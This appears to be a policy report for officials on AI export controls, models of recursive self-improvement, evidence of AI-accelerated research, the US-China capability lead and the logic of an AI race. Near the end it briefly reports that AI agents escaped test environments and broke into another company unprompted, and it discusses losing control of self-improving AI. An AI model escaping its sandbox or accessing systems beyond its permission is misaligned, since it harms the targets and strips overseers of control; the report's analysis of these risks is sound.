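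A sole supplier may not keep that position for long. As Western Europe recovered, the United States had to persuade governments there to restrict exports as well. Kim finds that by the Reagan years, the United States largely avoided adding broad trade restrictions to its military build-up against the Soviet Union. Refusal can also bring in competitors sooner, because a customer who cannot buy has a strong reason to pay someone else to learn to make the product. Current controls on AI chips raise the same problem.

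If there are several suppliers, the home state needs the others to keep refusing too. Suppose four other countries could supply the rival, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreed refusal. The chance that all four do so is about 66%. If the rival loses all 20 units when they all keep to it and only 4 when any of them breaks it, its expected loss is about 14.5. Each unit the rival loses must then prevent about 0.7 units of harm to justify the home state's own loss of 10, compared with 2.5 if the home state acts alone. With eight suppliers, the chance that all of them keep refusing falls to 43%.

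The chances that each seller will hold back are rarely independent, because once one leaves, the others have less reason to stay. A tight coalition also raises the price the rival will pay the first seller who breaks it. Britain and the Netherlands cooperated against Japan in 1940 and 1941 because they feared Japan and needed their oil and metals for their own war. Russia did about 45% of its trade with Germany on the eve of the First World War, so it would have lost a great deal by joining a British boycott. An official should therefore find out what each supplier would lose by refusing to sell and whether it also fears the rival.

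The home state may lose less by refusing only part of the exchange. Suppose one machine accounts for 1 of the home state's 10 units of gain and 4 of the rival's 20, and nobody else makes it. Withholding the machine is worthwhile if each unit the rival would have gained from it would do the home state more than a quarter of a unit of harm, and the rest of the trade can continue. But a narrow ban works only if the rival has no close substitute. When the United States restricted aviation gasoline of 87 octane and above in 1940, Japan bought large amounts of gasoline just below that grade.

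## Estimate how strongly AI progress feeds on itself

If nobody will sell a country AI chips and it has to develop its own, it will probably be months or years behind at first. In most industries such a delay matters less over time, but in AI it could matter more, because AI systems already do some of the research that produces better ones.

This feedback is called recursive improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, in which machines design ever better machines until an "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind. Milder forms already exist. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, then agents that could edit whole files, and now agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Agents that could build and train their own successors do not exist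 yet.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether "recursive self-improvement" should apply when people still do some of the steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve proposals. An official comparing two countries can leave the definition open and ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### Two developers on the same path

A simple model of the feedback is

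d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*φ*

where *A* is an AI developer's capability, *t* is time in years and *φ* is the strength of the feedback. This is the formula for the growth of a country's knowledge, applied to AI. Set the leader's capability at 1 today. Capability then grows at a rate of *A*^(*φ* − 1). If *φ* is 1, that rate is constant and capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year. If *φ* is below 1, growth slows as the remaining problems get harder, although better AI still helps. If *φ* is above 1, growth keeps speeding up.

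Suppose two developers follow the same path and the follower is three months behind. The table shows the capability gap, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at a given moment.

| Strength of feedback (*φ*) | Gap today | After 1 year | After 21 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 4.00 | – |

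The time lead, meaning how many months later the follower reaches the leader's present capability, is three months in every row. At *φ* = 0.5, the leader reaches 36 after ten years, when the follower is at 34.5. At *φ* = 1.5, the leader reaches 64 after 21 months, when the follower is at only 16, but the follower also reaches 64 three months later. An official who sees the leader's capability grow from 1.27 to 4 times the follower's could easily think that the follower has lost time, but it is still three months behind.

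Feedback alone can therefore widen the capability gap without lengthening the time lead. The time lead grows if the follower has fewer inputs, such as researchers and chips, and cannot make up the shortfall by copying. Suppose the follower's inputs let it move along the path at only 80% of the leader's speed. Its delay is then 3.75 months at the start and grows by three months each year, whatever the value of *φ*. The capability gap still depends on *φ*. At *φ* = 0.5 it levels off at about 1.56, while at *φ* = 1 it reaches about 3.5 after five years and keeps growing.

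At *φ* = 1.5 the leader's capability becomes infinite after two years, which is why the last cell of the table is empty. Real capability can't become infinite, so feedback this strong could only be temporary. A shortage of chips, electricity, data or good ideas would have to lower *φ* before that point.

### What past research implies about *φ*

Researchers usually estimate a related quantity, the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how little computing power the software needs to reach a given level of performance. To get from *r* to *φ*, start with

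growth rate of *A* = (research effort)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research, and its research effort rises in proportion to its capability, then the growth rate is *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so

*φ* = 1 + *λ* − *β* = 1 + *λ*(1 − 1/*r*)

Growth speeds up whenever *r* is above 1. If doubling the effort doubles the pace of research, *λ* is 1, and the three rows of the table correspond to *r* of 2/3, 1 and 2. Researchers can duplicate one another's work, which lowers *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, then *r* = 2 gives *φ* = 1.25, and the curve takes four years instead of two to reach infinity.

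Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI applied several statistical methods to this problem in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). One of their cases was the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep detailed records of the changes they test. The researchers estimated *r* for Stockfish at about 0.8, just too low for growth to accelerate. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software tended to be higher, with wide margins of error.

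Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used such estimates to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, even without additional chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, published later that year, used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. With *λ* at 1, the low end gives *φ* = −0.5, where growth slows sharply, and the high end gives *φ* = 1.7, where growth runs away in less than a year and a half. The central value gives *φ* of about 1.17, where growth runs away in six years.

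The range is wide partly because research effort is hard to measure. We have better figures for efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three for language models: an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of roughly fourfold improvement a year, and an academic estimate of about threefold. Threefold is about 1.6 doublings a year. At that rate, *r* would be 1.6 if research effort doubled each year and 0.8 if it quadrupled. The same progress could therefore mean accelerating or slowing growth, depending on how an analyst counts staff, their skill and the computing power they use.

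These estimates also may not apply to research done by AI, because they come from periods when people did nearly all the work. An AI system may be good at trying thousands of small changes but poor at noticing that the whole approach is wrong. If so, progress could run into diminishing returns sooner than we would expect from the historical record.

### Whether computing power limits the feedback

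The formula for *φ* assumes that research effort grows with AI capability, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If every research project needs a fixed amount of computing power and the supply doesn't grow, improving the AI researchers eventually stops increasing research effort. *λ* then drops out of the formula and *φ* falls to 1 − *β*, which is below 1 however capable the researchers are.

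The same limit applies to a partial speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. If all the work happened in sequence, those figures would mean that engineering takes 35% to 45% of the time. Even instant engineering would then make progress at most about 1.8 times as fast.

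Eth and Davidson think that computing power is less of an obstacle than this suggests. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can train more models of a given capability each year, which allows more experiments. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones.

But results from small experiments don't always carry over to large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more when developers used more computing power, so a researcher who tests one only on a small model could wrongly discard it. Forethought thinks this could plausibly form part of an argument for or against an explosion driven by software alone, depending on the rest of the model of AI progress.

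Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model it could, so more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back the researchers. Which result holds depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the AI models, so this evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

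#### Better algorithms and more chips

The contributions of algorithms and computing power to past AI progress are also hard to separate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated. Kaplan also regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two views are compatible because a company can use its chips to discover algorithms that later save computing power in training.

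Better data further complicates the estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with many combinations of published methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

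The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the estimates of three- or fourfold a year for the field. The gap may arise partly because some improvements help only in larger models, but the studies also measure performance differently. Patel and Han think that better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

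They also suggest that data could strengthen or weaken the feedback. AI systems that do research could test more quickly which data produce better models. But if developers run out of useful text and cannot replace it with AI-generated text, the main source of improvement in the first stage of training could stall.

### When partial automation becomes self-amplifying

AI does not have to do all the research for growth to accelerate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition that also covers research in which people still take part:

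*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, *χ* is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1.

Suppose a 10% rise in capability could make research 8% more productive but also makes further progress 5% harder. If half the benefit remains after testing, training and deployment, *R* is 0.5 × 8/5 = 0.8. If three quarters remains, *R* is 1.2. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks. If *A* is that cheapness rather than its logarithm, then *φ* = 1 + *χa* − *σ*, which gives 0.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A company could therefore raise *φ* above 1 by testing its agents' ideas faster, even if the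 agents were no better.

In this model, extra researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing *R*. A company that doubles its budget may improve its AI much faster without getting closer to self-amplifying growth. *R* could also pass 1 while progress is still slow enough to look ordinary.

The delay before an improvement helps with research also limits how fast a lead can grow. If that delay is *τ*, a small difference in capability cannot grow faster than ln(*R*)/*τ*. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a gap of 5% needs at least ten months to become 10%, no matter how many chips the leader has. A three-month delay would cut that minimum to about five months. Officials therefore have reason to find out how long the leading companies take to train and test each new model.

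#### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows Burtsev's results for five strengths of feedback. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence means much better performance on them. Burtsev set the threshold for AGI at 50% of the way to an assumed limit and the threshold for superintelligence at 80%.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
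|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years come from surveys of experts, and Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of growth, so these results are not forecasts. When *a* is 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. So an official who sees AI speeding up AI research cannot conclude from that alone that growth has become self-amplifying. When *a* is 3, *R* rises only modestly above 1 and falls back before AGI, but the capability gained during that period remains.

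*R* eventually falls in every scenario because progress gets harder near the assumed limit. A new type of model could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. Limited physical capacity can also slow progress without changing *R*. In one example, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows by about 28% a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it will take almost 16 more years to reach what superintelligence needs.

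#### What happens when rivals exchange research

Improvements can also pass between companies or countries. Suppose each of two developers has an *R* of 0.7 alone and gains another 0.4 units from each unit of the other's improvement. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round. Their joint progress is self-amplifying, although neither developer's progress would be on its own.

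Burtsev compares three such networks. Closed laboratories learn little from one another and gradually diverge. In an open network, each developer has an *R* below 1, but they exchange so much that they go from AGI to superintelligence in only 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. In a global competition, blocs of countries put in more effort but exchange less. As a result, they reach AGI sooner than the open network but take longer to get from there to superintelligence, at 4.5 years.

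All the parameters in this comparison are illustrative, so an official cannot use it to judge whether American and Chinese research would behave like any of these networks. It does show that joint research can speed up both sides' progress without increasing either side's lead. In that case, refusing to share might preserve the leader's time lead but also slow the leader's own progress.

### Why current measurements do not determine *φ*

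To estimate *φ*, an analyst needs to know how the growth rate changes as capability rises, with staff and chips held constant. If the growth rate doubles while capability rises fourfold, *φ* is 1 + ln(2)/ln(4), or 1.5. If capability rises a hundredfold instead, the same doubling gives a *φ* of only 1.15. Estimating *φ* from a speedup therefore requires a scale on which "four times as capable" has a definite meaning, and a way to remove the effect of any additional staff and chips.

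#### How much research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research the company's agents do. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Progress may depend most on the tasks agents do worst.

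These figures come closest to showing how much of the work AI could take over, but a completed task isn't necessarily a useful discovery. Agents also cost money to run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users among the researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. If research speeds up because a company spends more on agents, some of the gain comes from the spending and not from better AI.

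OpenAI's earlier data have the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that available computing power had also grown substantially. People also still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

#### How fast Anthropic's models improve

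METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining AI research at Anthropic, using internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it.

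METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic had most of the evidence METR considered most informative removed from the report, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

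Even an exact doubling would not determine *φ*, because a tool that doubles research speed once and never improves could produce it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the prospect seriously partly because METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is relevant evidence, but a bottleneck such as a shortage of chips for experiments may not show until the rest of the work has sped up.

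The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

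METR partly agrees, suggesting that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. But if Anthropic's pace has stayed the same since then, as nostalgebraist thinks, AI's growing contribution must have made up for a decline in something else. Better AI would then have kept progress from slowing without accelerating it further. We would expect this if *φ* is close to 1.

#### How well models predict text

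Before developers teach a model to answer questions or write programs, they train it to predict text. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed using the loss to compare progress across companies.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data on 13 OpenAI models for METR. The models go back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, and all were tested on the same set of text from OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

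AI assistance could have caused the break, but so could better management of ordinary research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and much more computing power at once. The loss would then fall rapidly even if *φ* were well below 1. The timing fits this explanation, since an OpenAI executive described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

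The data also have technical limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, which can affect the score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may result from how the data were measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and Kaplan explains that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If governments used loss alone to limit progress, companies could shift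 their effort to reinforcement learning.

The measures also differ on the recent acceleration. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend, while two broader capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

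Neither measure has units that give *φ* directly. A fall of 0.1 in loss could mean the model is 10% better at AI research or ten times better, and a rise of 22 points on a capability index is just as ambiguous. To estimate *φ*, analysts would have to compare how much research successive models get done with the same staff and chips.

Until such comparisons exist, an official can watch whether progress speeds up again. In the simple model, the growth rate doubles within a year if *φ* = 1.5 but rises by only 20% if *φ* = 1.17. A year of data from an index of log capability might be enough to detect the doubling. Distinguishing a 20% rise from noise in the benchmarks would probably take several years, and by then the rise would be much larger.

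## Judge whether an AI lead would last and prove decisive

Even if advances in AI greatly speed up further AI research, a follower can stay three months behind while the capability gap grows. The leader's advantage lasts only if the follower cannot make up those months by copying. It is decisive only if the leader can use that time to do something the follower cannot undo.

### How far behind Chinese models are

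Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible delay at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

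Other estimates give the lead as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months, because a gap of 2.7% takes eight months to close if the best score rises by 4% a year, and two months if it rises by 16%.

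The gap also fluctuates, shrinking when a strong Chinese model comes out and growing until the next one. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored 158 on the index against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's comparison of downloadable and closed models found that 8 points corresponded to about four months in early 2026. At that rate, Kimi K3 was about two and a half months behind Claude Fable 5.

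Moonshot's own results look similar. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks for which the company published results, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Developers choose which results to publish, so this count probably overstates Kimi K3's performance. An official should plan for a lead of between two and nine months, and should not revise that range every time a new model appears.

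### What a follower can copy

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such companies could make up the difference by inventing better methods, but they have no obvious advantage there, because testing a new method takes computing power and richer companies can pay researchers more.

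Copying methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a follower that understands a new method the day it appears must still train a model with it. That might take three months, during which the leader keeps working. Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their models.

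Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. It doesn't need much data: developers can distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller models learn less from it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a hard science test, while the largest of four smaller models distilled from it scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several times, but less than tenfold. If it cuts the need to a quarter, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is effectively behind by a factor of 2.5.

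#### How much distillation explains

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP, which reports these figures, warns that they are one company's allegations, and that the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models does not establish what caused it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

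The number of exchanges with American models doesn't establish how much Chinese models gained from them. Anthropic attributes about 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, but a model may learn more from the answers to a few well-chosen questions than from the answers to millions of routine ones. Training the same model with and without American outputs would provide better evidence, but Chinese companies have little reason to publish such a comparison.

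In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. This distinction matters most if the United States slows down. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and stops improving its models. If Chinese developers can keep up their present pace without new American models to copy, they catch up in seven months. At half that pace, they need 14.

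#### Falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford today's best performance in about 11 months. This estimate covers the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate.

Falling costs limit how long anyone can keep a particular ability scarce, but they do not by themselves shorten the time lead, because the leader's costs fall too. If the official fears that the rival will have an AI system able to design a certain weapon, refusing to cooperate may delay this by only a year or so. Falling costs are less reassuring if the official fears that the rival will have *better* AI than the home state.

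### Whether private models slow the leak

A company can make distillation harder by not selling access to its best model. Suppose it finishes a model in January, and a rival needs six months of access to match it. If the company sells access immediately, the rival catches up in July. If it waits until May, the rival catches up in November, and the lead lasts ten months instead of six.

Outsiders can test the American model only from May, so they would miss this longer lead and still measure a gap of six months. If the leading companies start keeping models private for longer, published estimates will increasingly understate the American lead.

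Keeping a model private has drawbacks too. The company earns nothing from it to spend on its next chips, unless it sells to a few trusted customers. Privacy also does little to prevent theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level stops the most determined attacks by states. They report that people generally place AI companies at level two or three. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model whether or not the company ever released it, but still needs enough chips and skill to run and improve it.

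How much a private model matters may depend on what its owner does with it. Epoch AI expects that companies with more chips will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. This could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China and expects this advantage to last for years, whereas the American lead in research is only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5, Parrack assumes that extra chips bring strongly diminishing returns.

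Returns to computing power diminish less when the chips run finished models. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a 17-fold difference. The United States would then still lead in the number of AI workers, even if Chinese models were just as good.

### The case for a decisive advantage

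A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how proponents of such a lead expect a country to get it.

The argument that an AI lead would last starts with AI systems that do most or all AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on the number and skill of human researchers, so the best AI would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if this happens quickly.

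The leader next turns its AI systems to military work. They might invent new weapons of mass destruction, coordinate huge drone swarms, or find ways to disable an enemy's command systems through cyberattacks. They might also automate industry. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Finally, the leader uses this superiority to stop every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force, and nobody can challenge it again. Some proponents hope for a gentler outcome. Aschenbrenner suggested that once an American victory was certain, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

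Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because Cortés had more than steel, guns and horses. He also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

### What a leader could do in seven months

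Strong feedback can widen the capability gap, but a follower on the same path still gets each new ability a fixed time after the leader. Suppose AI systems design a new drone, and each country would need 18 months to build it in large numbers. A leader that is seven months ahead would have the drones to itself for seven months, and slower production would not change that if it delayed both countries equally. The official should therefore compare the lead time with how long the leader would need to win a war or force a surrender once it had the weapon.

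A short lead would make one economy much larger than another only under an even more extreme assumption. Suppose two economies start equal and one is seven months ahead on the same growth path. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the leader's economy is about 17% larger than the follower's. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is about 50% larger. It would be ten times as large only if output grew about 50-fold a year. A lasting advantage in chips could produce a large difference with much slower growth, because the two countries would then be on different paths.

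Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being one step ahead would ever be decisive. A rival with slightly older AI might be able to defend itself against very advanced AI, even if present-day militaries could not. If we number successive levels of capability, a country might need to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at 15.

They draw a further doubt from Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and better AI does not immediately build them. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power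 in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the factories to benefit.

The historical argument is strongest for weapons that need new factories. It is weaker for software, which an army can install on drones it already has, and weakest for cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. But most of that record comes from human hackers. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. A cyberattack is therefore the most likely way for a short lead to do serious harm. The follower can reduce the danger by using its own slightly older AI to find and repair weaknesses first.

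Rivals would also have reason to interfere before the leader finished. They could steal the model, sabotage the data centres or threaten to bomb them. The leader also has to keep control of its own AI. If rapid self-improvement produces a system that no government can control, no government has a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard any of these objections as conclusive, since AI could also help companies protect their models. But the proponents' case, like the domino theory, depends on every step succeeding.

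### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can do terrible damage to a much stronger enemy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the fear that AI could change this by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, who modelled how small concessions add up, argues that countries could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

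The standard for success is very high. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that the leader stops them all is only 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each warhead, that probability rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The leader could not test the whole system in advance, and a single unexpected flaw could let many warheads through at once.

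A cyberattack on the rival's command system might stop every launch at once. A rival that feared such an attack could let local commanders fire if they lost contact, or automate the decision to fire. Either measure would protect deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

Fearon's argument seems right for a leader with a few months' advantage over a rival that knows it is behind, but nobody can say the same about AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Even if deterrence works, a leader could still gain a large advantage that falls short of a decisive one. A country protected from conquest by its nuclear arsenal can still lose its export markets, allies and influence.

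### How a larger prize undoes restraint

A government may act on its belief in a decisive advantage even if the belief is wrong. Conitzer analyses two parties who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever starts gets a benefit of 1, and each process does expected damage of *r* to both parties.

If the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does. When *r* is 1/4, both start and both are better off. When *r* is 3/4, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, because each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. When *r* is 3/2, starting hurts the party that does it, so neither starts.

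A second attempt may not add to the damage, because whether people can control such systems may not depend on how many parties try. With *r* at 3/2, neither party would then want to start alone, but if one starts, the other might as well join in and get the benefit. Conitzer compares them to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one lights them, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suggests that both might light candles out of habit, because they always have and expect each other to continue.

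The table adapts this second version by varying the prize for being first. A state that starts alone gets the whole prize, and if both start, each has a 50% chance of winning it. The damage falls on both states and is the same whether one or both start. A damage of 3 could represent a 10% chance of losing control of AI, with a loss of 30 if that happens. A damage of 9 would then represent a 30% chance. The first four rows show the home state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

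| | Prize 2, damage 3 | Prize 4, damage 3 | Prize 4, damage 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the home state starts | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Both start | −2 | −1 | −7 |
| Only the rival starts | −3 | −3 | −9 |
| Is mutual restraint stable? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Home state should start if the rival's chance of starting is above | 50% | 0% | 71% |

With a prize of 2, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Doubling the prize makes starting alone better than holding back, so both start and both lose. A larger shared danger makes restraint stable again, because even the winner of the race would expect to end up worse off. The prize is still 4 in the table's last column, although a state that lost control of its AI would probably not collect the prize either.

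Fear of coming second instead makes restraint depend on more trust. Suppose the state that loses the race suffers a further loss of 6 because the winner dominates it. In the last column, restraint is still stable if each state trusts the other, but the home state should now start if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to start, down from 71%. Inspections that reassure each side become more valuable as the loss from coming second grows.

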